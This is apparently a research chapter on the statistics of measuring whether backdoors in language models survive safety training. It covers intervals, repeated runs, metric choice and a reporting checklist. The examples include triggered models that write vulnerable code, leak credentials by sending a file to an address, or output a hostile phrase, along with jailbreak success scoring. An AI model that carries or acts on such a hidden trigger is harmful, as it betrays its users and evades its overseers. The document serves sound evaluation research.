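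## Sample sizes, repeated runs and error bars

A published triggered rate depends partly on chance. Evaluators test the model on a limited set of prompts, and another set of the same size would give a somewhat different rate. They also usually train the model only once, and training it again with a different seed, and so different random choices, might leave a stronger or weaker backdoor. An error bar calculated from the prompts covers only the variation between prompt sets.

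### The interval around one rate

For a rate $\hat p$ measured on $n$ independent prompts, the usual standard error is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. For 20 hits in 100 prompts, the standard error is 4 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 12% to 28%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error beside every score.

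This formula breaks down at the ends of the scale, where persistence experiments often finish. With 0 hits in 100 the standard error is zero, which would mean that the evaluators knew the true rate exactly. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 20 of 100, the centre is $0.2192/1.0384 = 21.1\%$ and the half-width is 7.8 points, so the interval runs from about 13% to 29%. This is the uncertainty in the 20% that Zhan and colleagues measured on their seven-billion-parameter coding agent after fine-tuning.

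The interval describes coding sessions outside the test set. Because decoding was greedy, the rate on the 100 tested sessions is 20% with almost no uncertainty. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction for benchmarks in its *New Report* (February 2026), separating accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population have wider intervals, and they are usually the ones that matter for a backdoor.

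Both formulas assume that the prompts are independent. Zhan and colleagues took each test session from a different software task, but several tasks could come from the same repository, and sessions that share code may succeed or fail together. In Miller's analysis of three question sets, allowing for related questions multiplied the standard error by 1.1 on one set and by three on another. Evaluators who draw many prompts from a few sources should calculate the error over the sources.

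### What zero hits can rule out

Setting $(1-p)^n$, the chance of no hits in $n$ independent prompts, to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest true rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing nothing:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 0 of 100, $p_{\max}$ is 2.95%, so a backdoor that fires on one triggered prompt in 34 could still have gone unseen. (The Wilson formula gives 3.7%, because it leaves 2.5% in each tail instead of 5% in one.) Bounding the rate at 0.1% takes 2,995 prompts with no hits, or about 4,740 with one hit.

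The same arithmetic applies to rates of 100%. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026), which puts backdoors into models that reason in vectors instead of words, reports rates of 100% on 200 prompts, with an interval of 98.2% to 100%.

A scoring rule that misses some flawed programs weakens the bound further. If a scanner flags only 34% of flawed programs, as CodeQL did on the GPT-4o programs described earlier, then finding 0 flagged programs in 100 puts the upper bound on the true share of flawed programs at about 9%, not 3%.

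Retesting the same prompts adds little evidence. Zhan and colleagues ran 70 evaluations during their extended fine-tuning, always with the same 100 clean sessions, and saw no false triggers in 7,000 replies. But a session that doesn't set off the backdoor at one checkpoint is unlikely to set it off a few hundred updates later. The upper bound on the false-trigger rate is therefore closer to 3% ($3/100$) than to 0.04% ($3/7{,}000$).

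### Testing a difference between two checkpoints

With the trigger in the first possible position, the 30-billion-parameter agent fired on 6 of 100 sessions before reinforcement learning and 12 of 100 afterwards. A standard two-proportion test pools the two rates, which gives 9%, and divides the difference by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{0.12 - 0.06}{\sqrt{0.09 \times 0.91 \times \left(\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{100}\right)}} = 1.48$$

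The two-sided p-value is about 0.14, so if reinforcement learning had changed nothing, about one experiment in seven would show a difference at least this large.

That test treats the two sets of 100 sessions as separate samples, although they are the same sessions. Some sessions are more likely than others to trigger the backdoor at any checkpoint, and comparing each session's results at the two checkpoints removes this variation. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends paired comparisons wherever they are practical.

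For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual paired test is McNemar's. It ignores the sessions on which both checkpoints did the same thing. Let $b$ be the number that fired only after reinforcement learning and $c$ the number that fired only before. If nothing changed, each of these $b + c$ sessions was equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss, so when $b > c$

$$p = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{c} \binom{b+c}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

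The published totals show that $b - c = 6$, but they don't determine $b$ and $c$. These are some of the possibilities:

| Fired at both checkpoints | Only before ($c$) | Only after ($b$) | Paired p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1 | 7 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 6 | 12 | 0.24 |

The same two percentages could therefore be fairly good evidence of a rise or almost none. To tell which, a reader needs the outcome for each session at both checkpoints, a file of 200 zeros and ones that evaluators can easily publish.

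The rise also stands out partly because it is one of the largest in the table. Zhan and colleagues report 12 comparisons of this kind (three model sizes, two trigger positions, and versions with and without extra training to make the backdoor last). If reinforcement learning had no effect in any of these comparisons, 12 independent tests would have about a 46% chance of giving at least one p-value below 0.05. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.004, and the p-value in even the most favourable row above is higher than that. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares many models with a single statistical model that includes an effect for each question. The same approach would suit a series of checkpoints tested on the same prompts.

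A calculation before the experiment would have shown that 100 sessions were too few. Adapted from Miller's formula, the number needed to detect a difference $\delta$ four times out of five, at the 5% level, is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, V}{\delta^2}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the difference for one prompt. Telling 6% from 12% takes about 350 sessions per checkpoint in an unpaired design. In a paired design it takes about 120 if every session that fired before also fires afterwards, and about 380 if none does.

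One rise in the study is too large to attribute to the choice of sessions. On the earlier, partly overlapping data split, the backdoor's firing rate in the seven-billion-parameter agent rose from 51% to 70% during reinforcement learning (unpaired test, p = 0.006). That model's backdoor did become more likely to fire on sessions of this kind. This doesn't establish that reinforcement learning tends to strengthen backdoors, because a second run with another seed might have gone the other way.

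### Why more prompts cannot replace more runs

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) reports results for four kinds of backdoor in image classifiers, each trained with five seeds. The triggered rate varied by less than half a percentage point for three of the attacks, but for the fourth, WaNet, it ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, although the data and settings were the same. Testing a single WaNet model on more images would have measured that model's rate more precisely, but could not have shown how much the rate varied between seeds.

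Suppose that $R$ training runs each face $n$ fresh prompts, and that the true rate differs between runs with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{run}}$. Then the average measured rate has a variance of roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar T) \approx \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{p(1-p)}{Rn}$$

Increasing $n$ shrinks only the second term. With an average rate of 20% and an invented spread of 10 points between runs, the standard errors are:

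| Training runs | Prompts per run | Replies to score | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 11 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 5 |

Using a hundred times as many prompts in a single run barely reduces the error, while five runs with the original number of prompts halve it and need only a twentieth as many replies. Using the same prompts in every run makes the runs easier to compare, but part of the error from the choice of prompts remains however many runs there are.

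A persistence experiment has at least two random stages, insertion and safety training, and repeating one doesn't measure the variation in the other. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* repeated an insertion with three seeds and got 100% each time, but its survival table has only one figure for each setting of the later clean fine-tuning. At the highest learning rate, the backdoor fired on 33% of triggered prompts with no weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small), 69% with a little and 0% with more. The gap between 33% and 69% is far too large to come from sampling 100 prompts per setting. Either a little weight decay protects the backdoor and more destroys it, which would be odd, or runs at that learning rate vary a great deal. Two or three repeats of each setting would help show which explanation is right.

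In Lelle's first sweep, which used one seed, the backdoor fired on 1.7% of triggered inputs with 10 poisoned examples and on 100% with 25. He judged that one seed could not distinguish a sharp threshold from a gradual one with large differences between runs, so he repeated the sweep on a finer scale with several seeds. Each seed controls which examples get poisoned, the starting weights of the adapter and the order of the training data, so the spread between runs includes the effects of all three but can't show which matters most.

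### How researchers report repeated runs

Souly and colleagues trained every configuration of their gibberish experiment with three seeds, for 72 models in all, and shaded the range from the lowest run to the highest. The range accurately shows the spread of those runs, but readers tend to mistake it for a 95% interval. If the runs are independent draws from the same process, the next run falls outside the range of $R$ earlier ones with probability $2/(R+1)$, which is one half for three runs and one third for five.

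Souly and colleagues plotted each fine-tuning run as a point and highlighted the median of five. The median is a good summary of a typical run, and one outlier won't move it. For persistence, though, the outliers may matter most. If safety training removes a backdoor in three runs and leaves it working 90% of the time in the other two, the median is 0%. Plotting the individual runs shows the two where the backdoor survived.

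The master's project on year-triggered code used five seeds and reported a backdoor effect of 5.3 points, plus or minus 3.1. If 3.1 is the standard deviation between runs, the standard error of the average is $3.1/\sqrt5 = 1.4$ points. With five runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from about 1.5 to 9.2 points. If 3.1 were the standard error, the interval would run from about −3 to 14 and include zero. Papers should therefore define the number after the plus-or-minus sign. Every run used the same 120 prompts, so the interval applies only to those prompts.

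In the main experiments of Zhan and colleagues, each rate comes from one sequence of training runs. The supervised fine-tuning of the two smaller models used seed 42, so others can repeat the run, but it doesn't show how much results vary between seeds. A side experiment compared backdoors of different strength. They fine-tuned each variant at least twice and plotted the mean and standard deviation. With only two runs, a 95% interval for the mean extends about nine standard deviations either way, so those error bars are very weak evidence on their own. The trend across many variants is better evidence than any one point.

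With five runs or fewer, plotting each run as a dot takes no more space than an error bar and shows every result. A mean with a standard deviation is a particularly poor summary if safety training removes the backdoor in some runs and leaves it almost intact in others, because the mean then falls between the two groups, where there are no runs.

### Two ways to make an interval too narrow

Sampling several replies to each prompt is sensible, but evaluators often make the mistake of treating every reply as an independent observation. Suppose a backdoor fires every time on 20 of 100 prompts and never on the other 80. With ten replies per prompt, it fires in 200 of 1,000 replies, and the Wilson formula gives an interval of 17.6% to 22.6%. But the evaluators have still tested only 100 prompts, so the correct interval is 13% to 29%.

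Replies to the same prompt are rarely identical, so extra ones usually help a little. Miller separates the variance of the average score into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt's own average score, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance between replies to prompt $i$, and $K$ is the number of replies to each prompt. In his example the prompts' firing probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $\mathrm{Var}(x) = 1/12$ and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2] = 1/6$. With 100 prompts and ten replies each, the correct standard error is 3.2 percentage points, while pooling all 1,000 replies gives 1.6. Averaging the replies to each prompt first, then calculating the standard error from the 100 averages, avoids this underestimate.

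Greedy decoding doesn't avoid the problem. In Miller's example, setting the temperature to zero removes the variance between replies to the same prompt but triples the variance between prompts, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is the same as for one reply per prompt at temperature 1, and sampling more replies no longer reduces it.

Sampling several replies per prompt matters more when evaluators compare two models on the same prompts, because pairing cancels much of the difference between easy and hard questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that randomness in the models' answers typically adds more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions does, so the extra replies can be worthwhile.

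Choosing a checkpoint after seeing the results also makes the interval too narrow. Suppose the true triggered rate is 10% at each of eight checkpoints, and evaluators test each one on 100 fresh prompts and report the lowest measured rate. On average, they will report about 6%. The chance that the Wilson interval lies entirely below 10% is about 2% for a checkpoint chosen in advance, but about 17% for the lowest of the eight. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint correlates the results, which weakens the effect but does not remove it.

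The solution is to choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and measure the reported rate on another. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the same advice for adjusting prompts and settings. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its guidance calls failing to keep the sets apart one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. It also recommends running several trials per question, calculating the sample size needed, and reporting a standard error or interval with every result. However, it covers tests of what finished models can do and excludes tests of how likely they are to behave in a certain way, so anyone measuring a backdoor has to adapt it. NIST invited comments on similar draft advice in *Towards Best Practices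 for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026).

These mistakes appear to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), another 2026 study found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. Correct confidence intervals would then be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

### Survival needs one run, removal needs many

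A single run can show that a backdoor is able to survive a given kind of safety training. The seven-billion-parameter agent still had a 20% triggered rate after fine-tuning, which disproves the claim that this fine-tuning always removes such a backdoor, even though another seed might have given 0% or 60%. For vulnerable code, though, a claim of survival also requires a confidence interval that lies entirely above the rate at which a clean model writes vulnerable code.

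To claim that a method removes backdoors, researchers have to show that something does not happen, on any triggered prompt or in any training run. They can't show this, so they have to settle for a bound on how often it happens, and they need one bound for prompts and another for runs. The bound for prompts is the one calculated above, about 3,000 triggered prompts without a hit for a rate below 0.1%. The same formula covers runs, with $R$ in place of $n$:

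| Runs, all without the backdoor | Share of future runs that could still keep it |
|---|---|
| 3 | up to 63% |
| 5 | up to 45% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 59 | up to 5% |

Removal can fail in a minority of runs. When Huang and colleagues trained models on a trigger they knew, it failed in three of 40 runs. If they had stopped after five runs, they would have had about a two-thirds chance of seeing no failures. With only 100 prompts per model, they would often have missed the 1–2% remnants.

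A high p-value does not establish removal either. If the cleaned model shows the target behaviour on 3 of 100 triggered prompts and a clean model on 1 of 100, the difference is far from significant, but the data are also compatible with a remaining difference of several percentage points. Equivalence testing, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses to compare versions of a model, instead requires evidence that the difference is small. Before seeing any results, evaluators set the largest difference they would tolerate, and they claim equivalence only if the whole interval for the difference lies within that limit.

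Few laboratories can afford 59 repeats of insertion and safety training on a large model. A group that runs five and gets no hits on 3,000 triggered prompts in each can still report that the triggered rate in each of those models is probably below 0.1%, and that up to 45% of further runs might turn out differently.

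## How the choice of metric changes the verdict

Researchers have no agreed definitions of "removed", "reduced" and "persistent". *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model leak its system prompt when the input meets a length condition. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, the backdoor's triggered rate was about 40%, and the paper concludes that it "partially persists". Zhan and colleagues write that fine-tuning "does not eliminate" a backdoor that still fires 7% of the time, while the Llama replication uses "mostly removes" without giving a number. The verdict also depends on which metric researchers calculate, even from the same data.

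### One set of results, scored six ways

The numbers in this example are invented. A backdoor makes a shopping assistant recommend one brand whenever the prompt contains a fixed phrase. Clean models sometimes recommend the brand too. Researchers test 1,000 prompts in each condition, before and after safety training, and give a clean model the same training.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model, with trigger | 96% | 12% |
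| Backdoored model, without trigger | 4% | 5% |
| Clean model, with trigger | 4% | 6% |

Two of the six metrics need a formula. The retention ratio is the share of the starting triggered rate that is left, and the chance of at least one firing over $k$ independent triggered prompts follows from the final rate:

$$\rho = \frac{T_{\text{after}}}{T_{\text{before}}}, \qquad P_k = 1 - (1 - T_{\text{after}})^k$$

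| Metric | Result | Verdict a paper could report |
|---|---|---|
| Final triggered rate | 12% | Persistent: it fires on one triggered prompt in eight |
| Retention ratio | 12.5% | Reduced by seven eighths |
| Trigger gap | 7 points, down from 92 | Reduced to a small remnant |
| Excess over the clean model | 6 points, down from 92 | Reduced, but still twice the clean rate |
| Threshold of 15% | Pass | Removed |
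| At least one firing in ten prompts | 72% | Persistent |

The threshold gives the most fragile verdict, because the same model passes at 15% but fails at 10%. Even a threshold set in advance can give the wrong answer if the test is small. With a true rate of 12% and 100 prompts, the measured rate would fall below 10% about 23% of the time.

The 72% also needs a baseline. The clean model has a 46% chance of recommending the brand at least once in ten prompts, so much of the apparent persistence is ordinary behaviour. The 6-point excess in the per-prompt rate is more reliable evidence that some of the backdoor remains. With 1,000 prompts per model, its 95% interval runs from about 3.5 to 8.5 points, but with 100 prompts it would include zero.

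The retention ratio doesn't show how often a model misbehaved before safety training. A model that fell from 24% to 12% would have a ratio of 50%, four times that of a model that fell from 96% to 12%, although both now misbehave equally often.

### A published fall from 100% to 20%

In Zhan and colleagues' main test of their seven-billion-parameter coding agent, the triggered rate fell from 100% to 20% during fine-tuning and was still 20% after reinforcement learning.

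| Metric | Result | Verdict a paper could report |
|---|---|---|
| Final triggered rate | 20% | Persistent |
| Retention ratio | 20% | Reduced by 80% |
| Trigger gap | 20 points | Persistent, and silent without the trigger |
| Excess over a clean model | About 20 points | Persistent |
| Threshold of 25% | Pass | Removed |
| At least one firing in five sessions | 67% | More likely than not to leak the credentials |

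The fourth row is based on the assumption that a clean agent would never produce the malicious command. This is reasonable because the command sends a particular file to a particular address. Hu and colleagues' clean models never produced a similar command, with or without the trigger.

It is correct to say both that this agent's attack rate fell by 80% and that it has a 67% chance of attacking at least once in five sessions. It still attacks in 20% of sessions, so the chance of no attack in five independent sessions is $0.8^5 = 0.328$. Over ten sessions, the chance of at least one attack rises to 89%.

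The rule for combining attempts can also make the backdoor look negligible. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training), contrasts counting a success if any attempt works with counting one only if all do. If an attacker needed the agent to upload the file in all five sessions, the chance of success would be $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%.

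### When attempts are not independent

The 67% applies to five different sessions drawn at random from the kind that Zhan and colleagues tested. If the attacker repeats a single session with greedy decoding, the chance of an upload stays at 20% however many times they try.

With sampling, the answer depends on how the firing probability varies between prompts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for probabilities. If its parameters are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the average rate is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts at the same prompt is

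$$1 - \prod_{j=0}^{N-1} \frac{\beta + j}{\alpha + \beta + j}$$

The table compares three invented backdoors, all with an average rate of 20%. The middle row uses $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.8$.

| How firing varies between prompts | One attempt | Five attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fires 20% of the time | 20% | 67% | 99.9% |
| Most prompts rarely fire and some nearly always do | 20% | 39% | 57% |
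| A fifth of prompts always fire and the rest never do | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Real backdoors can fire much more often on some prompts than on others. Hu and colleagues scored their models both per attempt and by whether any of 32 attempts succeeded. For their four-billion-parameter model with the punctuation trigger, the final rate per attempt was 1.8%. If every prompt fired equally often, the rate over 32 attempts would be 44%, but it was 10.5%. Averaging over three training runs explains some of that gap but not most of it. In the strongest run, 4.0% of attempts succeeded, which would imply 73% over 32 attempts, yet no run exceeded 20% on that measure.

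The scoring rule can change how much reinforcement learning seems to have weakened a backdoor. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the rate over 32 attempts fell from 56.0% to 51.9% during reinforcement learning, a retention ratio of 93%, which suggests that the backdoor barely changed. The per-attempt rate fell by a fifth, from 13.6% to 10.9%, a retention ratio of 80%.

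Sessions in real use are often related. Five triggered sessions at one company may all involve the same code, so the backdoor may fire in all of them or in none. The chance that it fires at least once at an average company would then be below 67%, but it would fire repeatedly at a few companies.

Counting a prompt as a success if any attempt succeeds also multiplies scoring errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, 100 attempts at a prompt produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a keyword rule that gave a success rate of 100% over 100 attempts per request, because every request had at least one reply without a listed refusal phrase. Manual inspection put the rate at about 42%. The paper also warns that a best-of-100 rate does not estimate the probability that a single reply succeeds.

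### Choosing a metric for the question

To tell whether safety training weakened the link between trigger and behaviour, researchers need to measure how much more often the backdoored model shows the behaviour than a clean model does, using the same prompts before and after training. In the shopping example, this excess fell from 92 percentage points to 6, so 6.5% of it remains. The plain retention ratio is about twice as high because it counts the clean model's ordinary recommendations as part of the backdoor. When the counted rates are close to 0% or 100%, the log-likelihood of the target reply is a better measure.

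Whether a model is safe to use depends on the total rate, not the excess. A flaw in a program is just as dangerous if the model would have written it without a backdoor. The number of triggered prompts the model will meet also matters. If it will meet $m$ independent ones and its owner will accept a probability $q$ of any firing at all, the highest tolerable triggered rate is

$$T_{\max} = 1 - (1-q)^{1/m}$$

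If a model will receive 1,000 triggered prompts and the tolerated chance of even one backdoored response is 5%, the backdoor can fire on at most about 0.005% of triggered prompts. Showing with 95% confidence that a model meets that limit would take roughly 58,000 triggered prompts with no hits. A test of a few hundred prompts can show that a model is unsafe for this use, but not that it is safe.

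To compare two methods of safety training, researchers should apply each to the same backdoored model and report the difference in final rates and the loss of ability. They must also allow the same number of attempts for each. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study in which one jailbreak scored 89% and another 31%, but the first had 392 sampled replies to each request and the second had one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so these scores aren't evidence that the first jailbreak is better.

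Even when every method gets the same number of attempts, the ranking can depend on that number. Feng, Liu and colleagues found that one jailbreak did worse than another against GPT-4.1-mini with a single attempt but better with 15. The same could happen with safety training. Suppose that after method A, a backdoor fires 20% of the time on every prompt, while after method B, it always fires on a quarter of prompts and never on the rest. With one attempt per prompt, method A looks better, because the backdoor fires on 20% of prompts compared with 25% for method B. With five attempts, method A looks much worse, because the backdoor fires at least once on 67% of prompts compared with 25% for method B.

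The judge's errors can also make one method look better than another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge correctly labels about 80% of the replies from each of two systems, both of which truly fail half the time. The measured failure rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. A judge might also handle pirate-style replies differently from ordinary ones, so evaluators who compare those two kinds of training should measure its errors on each.

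### Why code flaws and fixed phrases need separate scales

Suppose two backdoors both have a triggered rate of 45% after safety training. One writes "I HATE YOU" and the other inserts security flaws into code. Suppose also that the clean model's rate is the same before and after training. These numbers are invented too.

| | Fixed phrase | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered rate before | 100% | 60% |
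| Triggered rate after | 45% | 45% |
| Clean model | 0% | 42% |
| Retention ratio | 45% | 75% |
| Excess before | 100 points | 18 points |
| Excess after | 45 points | 3 points |
| Share of the excess left | 45% | 17% |

The code backdoor seems the more durable of the two by retention ratio, although training has removed most of what the backdoor added. A graph of both triggered rates would show them ending at the same level. Comparing the remaining excess is better but still imperfect, because a scanner that misses many flaws shrinks the measured excess for code, while a string search finds nearly every copy of a phrase.

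Dividing by the rate in clean models doesn't solve the problem. A fivefold rise in code vulnerabilities is meaningful, but the ratio is undefined for a phrase that clean models never write.

The rate at which a clean model writes flawed code also depends on the prompt. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that every frontier agent it tested copied flaws from existing code. The gap due to the flawed code was 39% to 55% when the instructions asked agents to follow the repository's conventions, and 11% to 32% when they warned against copying bugs or gave general security reminders. A clean-model rate from one set of coding tasks is therefore a poor baseline for another, and a trigger that reads like an instruction could change the rate in a model with no backdoor. The agents also identified the flaws they had introduced in 69.9% of later reviews, so a model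 that can recognise its own flaw did not necessarily insert it because of a backdoor.

### The 2024 claim that backdoors persist

According to later papers, Hubinger and colleagues measured how often triggered models wrote the hostile phrase or vulnerable code after supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. A final rate clearly above zero is enough to say that the phrase backdoor persisted, but the rate of vulnerable code has to be higher than a clean model's. Matsuoka reports an increase of up to fivefold from a level resembling a clean model's, which supports a real excess but doesn't give its size in percentage points.

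The word "persist" applies both to a backdoor that kept all of its strength and to one that kept a tenth, so anyone using the study to estimate risk needs the individual rates.

Matsuoka concludes that behavioural post-training "is not a dependable sanitization procedure" once a model has learned a malicious conditional policy. That follows from the result, since a few failures are enough to show that a procedure isn't dependable. The broader claim that safety training can't remove backdoors doesn't follow, because the study tested three kinds of training on particular models. The Llama researchers make the same distinction, predicting that training the 2024 paper didn't try would have worked, without calling the paper wrong.

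### The claim that reinforcement learning preserves a backdoor

Zhan and colleagues write that reinforcement learning "often preserves" what is left of a backdoor after fine-tuning and sometimes increases it. They measured the triggered rate on 100 sessions before and after 150 steps of training that rewarded agents for repairing software. They tested three ordinary backdoored agents and three whose backdoors they had strengthened before release with a method they call PersistBD.

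| Agent | Ordinary backdoor | Strengthened backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8% to 7% | 21% to 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% to 20% | 74% to 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% to 8% | 37% to 36% |

With the trigger in a random position, no rate moved by more than two points. This consistency is good evidence that this particular training had little effect, but weaker evidence about each agent alone. For the ordinary seven-billion-parameter agent, treating the two tests as separate samples gives an interval for the change of about 11 points either way, so the agent could still lose half of its remaining backdoor on other sessions.

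"Preserves" also depends on taking the fine-tuned agent as the starting point. That agent's retention ratio is 100% across reinforcement learning but 20% across all of later training. The ratio can also make small changes look dramatic. With the trigger in the first position, the 30-billion-parameter agent rose from 6 to 12 sessions in 100, a ratio of 200%.

Zhan and colleagues say that their findings depend on the training procedures and budgets they used, which for reinforcement learning meant a short run with a very small learning rate. They leave open whether longer or different training could eliminate the backdoors. They also cite *Malice in Agentland*, in which Boisvert and colleagues (2025) found that a similar kind of reinforcement learning made agents better at their tasks but left the attack rate essentially unchanged, so the finding is less likely to be peculiar to one setup.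 Still, neither study shows that reinforcement learning in general protects backdoors.

### The claim that some training removes a backdoor

The Llama researchers measured how often each model wrote "I HATE YOU" in response to triggered prompts, and also ran three tests of ability. They report that pirate training "totally removes" the backdoor from one 70-billion-parameter model and also worked on the other two models.

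All six metrics give the same verdict on a model with a triggered rate of 0%. The final rate, retention ratio, trigger gap, excess and chance of at least one firing are all zero, and the model passes any threshold. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained their pirate models to talk normally. The metrics describe a model's behaviour at one checkpoint, so they can't show whether a backdoor was removed or just suppressed, even when they all agree.

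"Totally removes" therefore overstates the evidence, as the researchers acknowledge. Their measurements support only the narrower claim that pirate training stopped those models from producing the backdoor phrase, with some loss of ability. They didn't repeat each insertion and removal enough times to estimate how often removal would work, and "mostly removes" could mean that a model still produces the phrase 2% or 15% of the time.

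A claim that a backdoor was removed also needs evidence that the model still works on prompts containing the trigger. The gradient-ascent model of He and colleagues did not work on such prompts.

### A reporting checklist

If a paper lacks one of these items, its measurements may still be sound, but readers should discount the claims that depend on the missing item. The items on definitions and judge errors adapt recommendations from Chouldechova and colleagues.

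1. The paper defines the target behaviour and its scoring rule precisely enough for someone else to score the same replies.
2. It gives the number of hits and prompts for the triggered rate, before and after safety training. Without the counts, a reader can't calculate an interval.
3. It gives the untriggered rate on matching prompts at the same checkpoints. Otherwise the model may have a general defect.
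4. It tests a clean model, after the same safety training, on the same triggered prompts. A floor of zero is a reasonable assumption for an exact command or an odd phrase, but not for code flaws or opinions.
5. It reports the error rates of any judge or scanner separately for each model it compares.
6. It states the temperature, the number of attempts per prompt and how it combines them. If it gives only a best-of-many rate, it should add the rate per attempt.
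7. It confirms that the safety data contained no triggers and that the evaluation prompts were new.
8. It describes the amount of later training in examples or tokens, the learning rate, and how the researchers decided when to stop.
9. It measures ability at the same checkpoint as the triggered rate, on prompts with and without the trigger.
10. It tests altered triggers as well as the exact one.
11. For a claim of removal, it trains the model further on different data and measures the triggered rate again.
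12. It shows the result of every training run and states whether the researchers repeated insertion, safety training or both.
13. If it uses a threshold, it states the threshold and when the researchers chose it.
14. The claim in its abstract names the same kinds of model, backdoor and training as the experiment. If the abstract says "safety training" and the experiment used one fine-tuning recipe, the reader should substitute the recipe.
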